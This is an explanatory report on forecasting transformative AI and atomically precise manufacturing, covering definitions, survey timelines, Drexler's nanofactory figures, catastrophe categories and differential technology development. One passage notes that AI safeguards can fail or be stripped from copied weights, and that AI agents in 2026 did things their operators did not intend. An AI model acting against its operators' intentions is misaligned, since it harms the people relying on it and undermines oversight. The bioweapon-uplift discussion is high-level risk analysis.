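# Advanced AI and nanotechnology: estimating whether and when they will arrive, and recognising early warning signs

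## Advanced AI, nanotechnology and what "transformative" means

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and atomically precise manufacturing (APM) could each change human life about as much as the industrial revolution did, for better or worse. Advanced AI means computer systems that can do most or all of the work that now requires human intelligence. APM means building products to an exact atomic design, using machines the size of large molecules to guide smaller molecules into position. Governments, companies and philanthropic funders want to know whether each technology can work, roughly when it might arrive, and what signs they would see in the years before.

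AI is advancing quickly, and there are many measurements of its progress. Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) has a detailed theoretical design, mostly from the 1980s and early 1990s, but progress has been slow and there are few measurements. Much of the disagreement about when either technology will arrive is about what would count as arrival, so definitions matter more than usual.

### Transformative AI

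The usual definition of transformative AI is the one that Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving): AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He conceded that this leaves a great deal to judgement, and added a more detailed test with three descriptions, any one of which is enough:

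- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages.
- An AI technology in its own right, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of the transition.

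A system can meet the detailed test without meeting the short definition. The test's description about jobs concerns what a system is capable of, so even an unreleased system could meet it, but the short definition requires the world to actually change.

Open Philanthropy later published a note on the term "transformative" because most people who met it took it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, which usually refers to a much smaller change. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the shift that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. According to the note, the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may have been all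 but guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later. Likewise, the change brought by transformative AI could become more or less unavoidable decades before people live through it.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) argued that the term "transformative" needed subdividing. They found four earlier definitions somewhat ambiguous, so they turned to economic history to see what transformative changes have in common. They concluded that such changes are practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Removing electricity now, for instance, would very likely kill huge numbers of people by disrupting healthcare and trade. Transformative changes differ in breadth (how many aspects of life they affect) and extremity (how large they are for their time). Nuclear weapons permanently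 changed war and diplomacy but had little effect on most of daily life. Electricity affected nearly every aspect of life, but did not by itself change the long-run trend in measures of human welfare as the industrial revolution did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use these distinctions to define three levels of transformative change.

| Level | The change it could bring | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
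| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, mainly within one domain such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life; a pervasive rise in productivity is a key indicator | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | As broad as that, and extreme enough to alter the measures of human progress radically or to reverse trends that once looked irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

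The middle row can mislead readers who move between papers, because what Karnofsky calls transformative AI belongs in the bottom row. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) use the term even more loosely, for any advance that could affect society in significant and hard-to-reverse ways, such as language models that corrupt the online information ecosystem. This report uses "transformative", without a qualifier, to mean change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

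One weakness of the three levels is that they classify a technology by its potential. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose this because nobody can be certain in advance what a technology will do, but it makes the label easy to apply and hard to withdraw. They also leave open whether the smaller transformations must come first. If a radical transformation can happen without them, society loses what might have been its most obvious warning.

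The scheme can also apply to technologies other than AI. Karnofsky lists radically improved manufacturing, with APM as one possibility, among the other developments that could transform the world on this scale.

### General intelligence and high-level machine intelligence

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by their abilities. *Transformative AI*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Alignment Forum, draws this contrast explicitly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as one that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The simplest definition of AGI is a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, but other definitions vary widely.

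Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records, uses a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. The news site Cybernews used a less demanding definition when it questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Its definition was a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of them said that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can build it. These percentages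 deserve little weight because the sample is small. Still, some researchers think AGI is already here, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel expects it around 2050 if it comes this century, so they probably have different kinds of system in mind.

Many expert surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence" rather than "AGI". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". This definition is stricter than the one Karnofsky quoted for the same term in 2016, which required only that machines could perform most professions at the level of a typical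 human.

In the same survey series, the research group AI Impacts asks some participants about "full automation of labour", which covers occupations instead of tasks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest round, which collected answers in December 2024, the 50% date was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. This 56-year gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. It is also about three times as large as the change in the date for all tasks since 2016, when that date was 2061.

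Grace and colleagues, who found a similar gap a year earlier, do not know what causes it. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation", or may consider adoption rather than feasibility despite the instruction. The occupations question also follows several questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about specific cases may lead people to give later dates.

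A system can be transformative without meeting the definitions of high-level machine intelligence or AGI. Suppose a company builds a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments so well that technology starts to advance as sharply as it did in the industrial revolution. The system cannot wire a house or sell insurance. Once the faster progress has transformed the economy, the system counts as transformative AI. It is not high-level machine intelligence, because electricians are still better at wiring houses. It is also not AGI on the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because it cannot sell insurance, which is a non-physical occupation.

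High-level machine intelligence could also arrive without the transition, for example if a laboratory had a machine that could do every job better and more cheaply than human workers, but every government banned its use.

### Nanotechnology and atomically precise manufacturing

Governments fund a wide range of research as nanotechnology. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative defines it as understanding and controlling matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres, where unusual phenomena make new applications possible. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and an atom is often 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres across.) Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) quotes this definition and notes its breadth, with examples ranging from carbon nanotubes to microscopes that can pick out single atoms. Most of that work has little to do with using molecular machines to build things.

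The engineer Eric Drexler meant something narrower. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described tiny mobile "assemblers" that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, an idea called molecular nanotechnology. He considers his later, more technical proposal, APM, better supported. In the version he described to Open Philanthropy, a desktop-sized "nanofactory" takes in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Arrays of molecule-binding devices, driven by equally tiny motors and gearboxes, then carry the reactive molecules into place, following a data file much as a 3D printer does. The machinery determines which molecules meet, where, and in what order, whereas in ordinary solution chemistry they drift about until they meet. Drexler calls the popular phrase "atom by atom" technically inaccurate, and he does not claim that such a factory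 could make every possible object.

APM still lacks a precise definition that everyone accepts, and the word gets attached to things that differ enormously in difficulty. Ben Snodin, a researcher who has worked on nanotechnology strategy, separates three nested versions:

- **Core APM** is a system of nanoscale machines, each with exactly the intended atomic structure, that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful products which are atomically precise as well. "Mechanically" means that the machines control the motion of the molecules until they bond to the unfinished product.
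- **Complex APM** is core APM as a highly intricate system of very stiff parts that works in a vacuum and performs many operations per second. It feeds its output into progressively larger assembly systems, so that products range from the nanoscale up to a metre and beyond. The definition relaxes slightly here: machines and products need only be mostly precise, and assembly only mostly mechanical.
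- **Consequential APM** is complex APM that can make a range of complex, very high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery turning out a kilogram of product within three days.

Only consequential APM is clearly comparable to transformative AI. Its thresholds are lower than what Drexler claims, but still striking. If the machinery can make more of itself at the threshold rate, one kilogram of it becomes about a tonne in thirty days. Advanced nanotechnology is a broader category that covers any nanoscale machinery with roughly similar manufacturing abilities, including designs that rely less than APM does on stiff parts or mechanical positioning.

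The ribosome, the molecular machine in every living cell that joins amino acids into proteins, is nanoscale and atomically precise, and so are the proteins it makes. It therefore counts as core APM, so core APM is certainly possible. It meets almost none of the criteria for complex APM, since it is soft, works in water, makes only chains of amino acids and does not supply a hierarchy of larger assemblers.

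DNA origami, the technique of designing DNA strands that fold themselves into a chosen three-dimensional shape, is harder to classify. The shapes can be intricate and the designer specifies them in advance, but the strands bind to each other in solution without a machine putting them in place. DNA origami therefore doesn't meet even the core definition, although somebody might one day build a core APM machine out of folded DNA.

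A carbon nanotube is a material. It might make an excellent part for a nanofactory, but it assembles nothing.

Open Philanthropy doesn't count nanotubes or DNA origami as atomically precise manufacturing (APM) because neither allows programmable manufacturing of objects large enough to see. The ribosome would fail that standard too. So someone who says nature already does APM and someone who says nobody has come near it may agree on the facts and differ only on the definition.

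Two routes might lead from today's laboratories to the complex version. The hard path starts from scanning probe microscopes, whose fine tips can pick up individual atoms and set them down elsewhere. Researchers at IBM used one to spell out the company's name. These tools give excellent control, but each weighs a tenth of a gram or more and handles one atom at a time, so output is minute. The soft path starts from proteins and DNA, which assemble themselves in huge numbers but are floppy. Drexler prefers the soft path and has sketched a first step, a self-assembling printer that works in solution. Its head would move in increments of about a nanometre and uncover chosen sites on a surface so that drifting building blocks could attach there. Later generations would have to become stiffer and drier until they no longer needed the water. The physicist Richard Jones also favours soft methods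 but doubts this last step, because he sees no clear way to get from soft machines to hard ones, though he cannot rule it out. Philip Moriarty, another physicist, was more enthusiastic about the hard path when Open Philanthropy interviewed him.

### What a forecast is a forecast of

Even when the event is precisely defined, a "timeline" may mean the probability that the technology is feasible, the probability that it arrives by some date, or the median arrival date.

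In the debate about APM, a technology is feasible if a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build it at all, regardless of cost or date. AI surveys use the word in a more practical sense, in which a task becomes feasible at a particular date. Grace and colleagues asked when individual tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a system to do the task in less than a year if it chose to.

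The probability of arrival by a date depends on feasibility and on speed:

P(arrives by year *t*) = P(feasible) × P(arrives by year *t*, if feasible)

The median date is the year in which the left-hand side reaches 50%. Suppose someone gives complex APM a 40% chance of being feasible and, if it is feasible, a 50% chance of arriving by 2100. The probability of arrival by 2100 is then 20%. This person has no overall median date, because the probability of arrival never exceeds 40%. The year 2100 is only their median conditional on feasibility, and people often quote conditional medians without the condition.

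The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI forecast is easy to misread in this way. Its median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, assuming AGI happens, gave 2050 as the median year, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance that the median year implies gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, which is between 2050 and 2065, perhaps in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly. Strictly, the panel was forecasting the year in which most of its own members will agree that AGI exists, which could come later than AGI itself.

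Forecasts can depend on other conditions that are easy to miss. In the AI Impacts surveys, respondents answer the question about high-level machine intelligence on the assumption that science continues without major negative disruption. Forecasts of advanced nanotechnology often come in two versions, one assuming that transformative AI arrives first and one assuming that it doesn't.

A median also doesn't show how likely the technology is to arrive in the early years, which are often what a planner cares about. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, but he offered no median. A reader could accept his estimate and still expect the technology to arrive in the next century.

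Survey medians also depend on how the questions are asked and how the answers are combined. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's pairs and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Nobody knows which form of the question is more accurate, so the published figure gives them equal weight.

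In late 2026, AI is much further along than APM. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on mathematical discovery with AI, reports a general feeling that the reasoning ability of AI systems went through a "phase transition" in the previous eight or nine months. Nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution has followed yet. The core version of APM exists in nature, and laboratories can move single atoms and fold DNA into shapes, but nobody has demonstrated a machine that meets the complex definition.

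## Why the same technology could do great harm and great good

Hopes and fears about advanced AI and APM mostly start from the same description of the technology:

- It is general, so it can do or make a very wide range of things.
- It makes those things much cheaper.
- It can add to its own productive capacity, so a small start can lead to a very large output.
- It serves whoever holds it, whatever that person or government wants.

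If all of this is true, great benefits and great harms will become possible at about the same time. We can't tell from this argument which will be larger, and the argument is weaker for a technology that fits only part of the description. For example, penicillin is cheap and has saved many lives, but nobody could use it to attack a city. Nuclear explosives are immensely powerful, and American engineers once hoped to dig harbours with them, but they need rare material and can only produce explosions.

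### How well AI fits the description

AI is already fairly general. A single language model can write software, translate a contract, tutor a student and suggest a laboratory protocol, although AI is much weaker at physical work. AI also makes expertise cheaper. Training a model is expensive, but each further copy costs only the chips and electricity that run it, so people can buy expertise by the minute that used to take up a professional's day.

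It is less clear how fast AI can multiply its own capacity. Copying software takes minutes, but each copy needs chips to run, and the factories that make chips and the power stations that supply them with electricity take years to build. AI could also do the research that improves AI, and this might need less new hardware than running more copies.

The claim that AI serves its holder needs the most qualification. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so customers can't use everything a model is able to do. These safeguards sometimes fail, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can try to remove the safeguards. An AI system may also do things that none of its operators wanted, as agents did in several incidents in 2026. If anything, this makes the outlook worse, because people get the benefits only if the system does what they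 intend, while the harms can happen whether or not it does.

### Drexler's figures and the arithmetic of doubling

The description of APM comes largely from Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book on the physics of molecular machinery. Open Philanthropy reproduces the list of capabilities Drexler proposed there, but whether any real machine could attain them is a separate question.

| Capability | Drexler's figure | Rough equivalent |
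|---|---|---|
| Precision in placing reactive molecules | About 0.1 nanometres | The width of a small atom |
| Assembly speed of one device | Over 1 million operations per second | |
| Time to assemble a 1 kg object | Under 10,000 seconds | Less than 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Time for production systems to double the capital stock | Under 10,000 seconds | Up to eight or nine doublings a day, or more |
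| Strength of large components | Over 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals | About twenty times the strength of piano wire |
| Computing efficiency | 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt | |
| Conversion between electrical and mechanical power | Over 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre | A large power station's output through one cubic centimetre |

The book originally gave the strength in gigapascals instead of pascals, which made it a billion times too high. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that this was a typographical error.

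Some of the figures can be checked against each other. Drexler also proposed a compact computer that performs 10²¹ instructions per second. At the efficiency in the table, it would draw 100,000 watts, about as much as fifty electric kettles. This is exactly the amount of heat he proposed to remove from a system of one cubic centimetre.

The assembly speeds depend on enormous numbers of devices. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, a single device performing a million operations per second would need about 1.6 trillion years to make a kilogram. Making it in 10,000 seconds would take about five thousand trillion devices working in parallel. The devices are small enough that this many could plausibly fit inside a desktop machine, but the only practical way to make them all is to have the machinery make more machinery.

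Suppose that one kilogram of machinery does nothing except copy itself. After *n* doublings there are 2ⁿ kilograms. A million tonnes is 10⁹ kilograms, so *n* = log₂(10⁹), or about 30. The time this takes depends on the doubling time:

| Starting from 1 kg | Doublings | At 10,000 seconds each (Drexler) | At 3 days each (Snodin's threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tonne | 10 | 28 hours | 30 days |
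| A thousand tonnes | 20 | 2.3 days | 60 days |
| A million tonnes | 30 | 3.5 days | 90 days |

Snodin's doubling time is about 26 times as long as Drexler's, yet the machinery still reaches a million tonnes within a season.

Both columns ignore limits on feedstock, energy and heat removal. Suppose each kilogram takes 10 kilowatt-hours to make, somewhat less than the electricity needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium. The last doubling produces half a million tonnes. On Drexler's schedule, this doubling would draw about 1.8 trillion watts for nearly three hours, roughly half of the world's average electricity output. On the three-day schedule, it would draw about 70 billion watts, the output of several dozen large power stations. Real growth would therefore slow well before the end of the table. By then, production would be limited by energy, raw materials, land and good designs rather than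 by the number of factories.

An APM factory would also do what its holder wants more reliably than an AI system, because it has no aims and follows a data file. Drexler has suggested designing nanofactories to make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. This would help as long as every factory had the restriction, because a single unrestricted factory could make more unrestricted factories.

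### What people could gain from it

Cheap manufacturing would be the broadest benefit. A mature nanofactory would use common elements, process most of its own inputs and waste, and cost little because another nanofactory made it. Goods that are expensive today because they are hard to make could cost little more than their materials and energy. Things that are expensive for other reasons would stay expensive. For instance, very cheap solar cells and batteries would reduce the price of solar power, but land and installation would still cost money.

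Medicine is a promising use because many diseases begin with molecules and cells, and nanoscale devices could act at that scale. Stronger, lighter materials would improve almost anything that moves. Cheap carbon-capture devices could return atmospheric carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. Local production would also help a country depend less on distant suppliers if it had to make medicines or repair infrastructure during a disaster.

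Some less ambitious versions of these benefits already exist in laboratories. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes DNA origami structures that can carry a drug and change shape to release it at a certain acidity. A typical flat structure has about 200 sites where chemists can attach dyes, metals or enzymes. Researchers can also pattern hydrogen-coated silicon atom by atom to make wires and logic gates. The paper counts all of this as APM, using the term more loosely than this report does. Drug carriers made of folded DNA still have trouble surviving in the human body. These techniques are good evidence that atomic precision is useful, but they are little evidence about the much larger benefits that depend on a nanofactory.

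### How the same abilities could cause a catastrophe

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world greatly changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

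Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes today's world as having limited policing, weak global governance and people with a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He distinguishes four ways a technology could be disastrous under these conditions.

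| Category | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that some individual or small group will almost certainly cause it | A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do it | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first survives |
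| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful action, and the harms add up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one |
| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | The technology has a hidden danger, and people who use it in good faith set off a disaster | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter |

Cheap weapons made with APM could create a Type-1 vulnerability. Nuclear bombs are hard to make because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The military uses of APM that most worried Open Philanthropy included new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium that would be much easier to produce. Someone with a nanofactory would still need the uranium, but would no longer face one of the main obstacles to using it. A factory that builds parts on the spot would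 also shorten the cycle of designing, testing and improving a weapon.

Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving that number would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only about 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a given technology. It might take one, a thousand or a million. Halving the supply makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. That gap is about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If each order of magnitude is equally likely, the gap covers 5% of a range spanning six orders of magnitude and 10% of a range spanning three.

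States with APM could face a Type-2a vulnerability. Chris Phoenix, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, told Open Philanthropy that the technology could set off an arms race or lead one nation to use force to stop another from acquiring it. Exponential growth helps explain his worry. If two countries both double their arsenals every 10,000 seconds and one starts a day earlier, it gains 8.64 extra doublings and has about 400 times as many weapons as its rival for as long as both keep growing. If doubling takes three days, a day's head start gives it only 26% more weapons, but a month's gives it about a thousand times as many.

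Nuclear deterrence became more stable in the 1960s, when each superpower could be reasonably sure of striking back after an attack, largely because its missile submarines were hard to find. A country whose rival will be 400 times stronger by tomorrow can't rely on being able to strike back. APM might also make conquest more profitable. Bostrom mentions that some automated manufacturing technology could make physical resources more valuable, and many scholars credit peace partly to the low economic return on seizing territory.

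A Type-2b case is harder to picture, but carbon provides one. The air contains roughly 900 billion tonnes of it, available to anyone with the right machinery. If everyone alive took ten tonnes to make things, the concentration of carbon dioxide would fall to about its 2010 level, which most people would welcome. If everyone took a hundred tonnes, they would use up nearly all of it, apart from whatever the oceans gave back, and plants would starve, even though no single household had done anything terrible.

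Shvydun and colleagues argue that risk assessments often overlook APM's potential to offset the dangers it creates. It might help somebody engineer a worse pathogen, but it would also help others make vaccines, cures and medical tools. States might also replace nuclear weapons with more precise ones that are more useful to them and less likely to end civilisation. Both seem possible, but it matters how quickly attackers and defenders can act. Even with instant manufacturing, doctors would have to identify a new pathogen, find an effective vaccine or treatment, check that it is safe and distribute it, while an attacker would need only one release to succeed.

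### Grey goo

In the best-known nanotechnology disaster scenario, tiny self-replicating machines outcompete living things and consume the Earth's resources to make more copies. People often call this "grey goo", but Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, prefers "global ecophagy", the eating of the whole environment. Drexler himself described the danger in *Engines of Creation*.

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that fears of runaway self-replicating machines had hampered public debate and distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition between states. He and Phoenix had just published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, whose main point is that molecular manufacturing doesn't need such machines because other systems would be simpler and more efficient.

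The thirty doublings depend on factories making factories, but a factory can help build another one without being able to survive in the wild. It can stay in one place, run on mains power and work only with prepared molecules piped in from outside. A goo machine would have to find its own energy, break down whatever matter it came across and carry the complete instructions for building itself, all while exposed to weather and bacteria. A manufacturer would have no reason to add those abilities. Drexler therefore argues that grey goo could not happen by accident and that somebody would have to design it deliberately.

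If he is right, grey goo would be a weapon rather than a Type-0 vulnerability, and its category would depend on whether a state or a small group built it. Phoenix thinks someone will probably try to build it eventually, but both he and Drexler consider other risks from APM more likely and expect them to matter sooner. Richard Jones and the scientist Adam Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that such a catastrophe is distant and perhaps unlikely. Nobody has established whether grey goo is possible, or how much a working nanofactory would help someone make it.

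The argument against accidents is persuasive for machines designed for ordinary manufacturing, but engineers sometimes overlook things, as a famous case from nuclear testing shows. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would react, and both did. Bostrom remarks that we were lucky the mistake was in the later calculation.

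### Evidence from AI in 2025 and 2026

Nearly everything about APM is still theoretical, but AI is already in wide use, so researchers can start to measure its benefits and harms. Biology is a good field in which to study both because the same knowledge can be used for medicine and weapons. It is also where Bostrom's Type-1 threshold is easiest to reach. In one of his scenarios, five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a pathogen that kills billions. He thinks civilisation in such a world would probably last no more than a few years.

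*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use AI language models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. That is about four people against five, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the whole workflow.

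The results for individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four out of five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but even this was not quite statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean AI was a hindrance) to 2.62. So AI models from mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of virologists, but they may have helped somewhat. Models have improved a great deal since then, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer ones.

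The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more worrying. It reports that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. That is much weaker evidence than a finding that the models would help, and companies have reasons to be cautious. Written tests like these can also detect knowledge in a model that novices don't yet manage to apply in the laboratory, so the report and the trial don't necessarily conflict.

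The most discussed beneficial case is also in biology. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen disputes how much credit Claude deserves. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

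If the Copenhagen group is right, the case is poor evidence that AI can make discoveries unaided. Claude might still have sped up the work, but it's hard to tell by how much because the enzyme discovery, unlike the trial with novices, had no comparison group working without AI. Claims about the benefits of AI in science will often have this problem, since each discovery happens only once.

### Whether the effects would come slowly

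Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think that both sides of the argument exaggerate the speed of change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish three steps, each of which can only move so fast: progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factories, for example, gained little from switching to electric motors until their owners had rearranged whole buildings and ways of working around the motors.

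Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making the models themselves safe. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster, and the model often lacks the context to distinguish them. They would put more of the effort into defences outside the model, such as the filters email services use against phishing, and they expect AI to strengthen many of these defences.

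Their objection is mostly about speed. They can accept that AI is general and that people will use it in both helpful and harmful ways, and still expect institutions to have time to adapt. The same reasoning applies to APM. Rapid doubling would remove the delay in building factories, but people would still have to design products, learn to use them and get regulatory approval.

One reply is that slow adoption on average gives little protection against the fastest adopters. A hospital may take years to approve a new system because mistakes could kill patients, but a terrorist doesn't need approval, and an army that fears its rival may skip some of the usual checks. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. In Bostrom's Type-1 cases, the danger comes from a few unusual people, so the typical pace of adoption is a poor guide to the risk.

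Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that attackers face practical obstacles too, and the trial supports them, because most of the novices failed with or without AI. It is unclear how long those obstacles will last. Better models could give clearer advice during lab work, and automated laboratories could do some of the manual work. Their objection is stronger for benefits that need large institutions to cooperate than for harms that don't.

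### Why the order of arrival matters

If a technology can do both great harm and great good, its overall effect may depend on what else exists when it arrives. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, gives two historical examples in a chapter. There was no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, the pandemics that followed Europeans to the Americas could have been avoided. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, people might have settled beyond Earth by the Cold War, making a nuclear war less likely to end the human species.

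This idea is called differential technology development. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, though the practice is much older. During China's Warring States period, the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi developed and taught defensive warfare, hoping to make conquest impractical.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turn it into a strategy for funders and regulators. They propose delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it:

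- safety technologies, which make the risky technology itself less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal power station;
- defensive technologies, which protect people from the harm, as a vaccine does;
- substitute technologies, which do the same job with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

In AI, this might mean working on ways to control AI systems reliably before making them much more capable, and getting better at detecting new pathogens before models can help people create them. For APM, it might mean finding out how to build a nanofactory that can't make weapons before anyone builds one that can.

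The strategy requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Changing the timing is harder, judging by the many past attempts to restrict technologies that Sandberg reviews in *Differential Technology Development*. Bans tend to work only when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can decide on the ban and enforce it. None of the bans he reviewed worked completely.

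On these criteria, APM would be much easier to restrict early than late. Few organisations are working towards it now, and there is little commercial demand for the first steps. A finished nanofactory might sit on a desk, copy itself and be something almost everyone wants. The best time to act is therefore before anyone can show that action is necessary. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people have the most influence over a technology when they know the least about its effects. AI is further along, and training the most capable models takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide, but the incentives are very strong and many companies and governments are involved. Anyone with a finished model's weights can copy them.

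Market incentives are a further difficulty. Nielsen describes the problem as aligning the values and institutions of a liberal society, including the market, with differential technology development. Companies usually earn more from capable products than from protecting people who aren't their customers. Bostrom also warns that if the dangerous technology permanently has the advantage over any defence against it, developing technologies in a better order only delays the danger.

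Snodin does not know whether nanotechnology would be good or bad on balance. He guesses that if it arrived within about twenty years, and before transformative AI, there would be a 70% chance of effects as dramatic as the ones described here. These could include widespread access to terrible weapons, or new state weapons that are either more dangerous or less dangerous than nuclear ones. Nanotechnology could also make computers cheaper, which could bring transformative AI sooner. He is unsure whether he would rather learn that advanced nanotechnology was coming earlier or later than expected.

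He still thinks speeding it up is probably a mistake. Visible progress would attract more money and researchers, which would make the acceleration hard to reverse if it turned out to be harmful. Waiting leaves time to learn more about which effects to expect.

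## Whether the technology can be built at all

Every forecast of whether or when a technology will arrive includes a judgement, stated or not, about how likely it is to be feasible. The probability of arrival cannot be higher than that likelihood. Few AI researchers doubt that AGI is feasible, judging by the Cybernews poll, but the feasibility of complex APM is still disputed about forty years after Drexler proposed it.

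### The argument of *Nanosystems*

In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) argued that once chemists could design protein molecules, they could build machinery that positions reactive groups of atoms precisely, and then use it to make devices to complex atomic specifications. He worked the idea out at length in his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991). The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supervised the thesis, and MIT's records list it under the Department of Architecture. *Nanosystems* grew out of the thesis.

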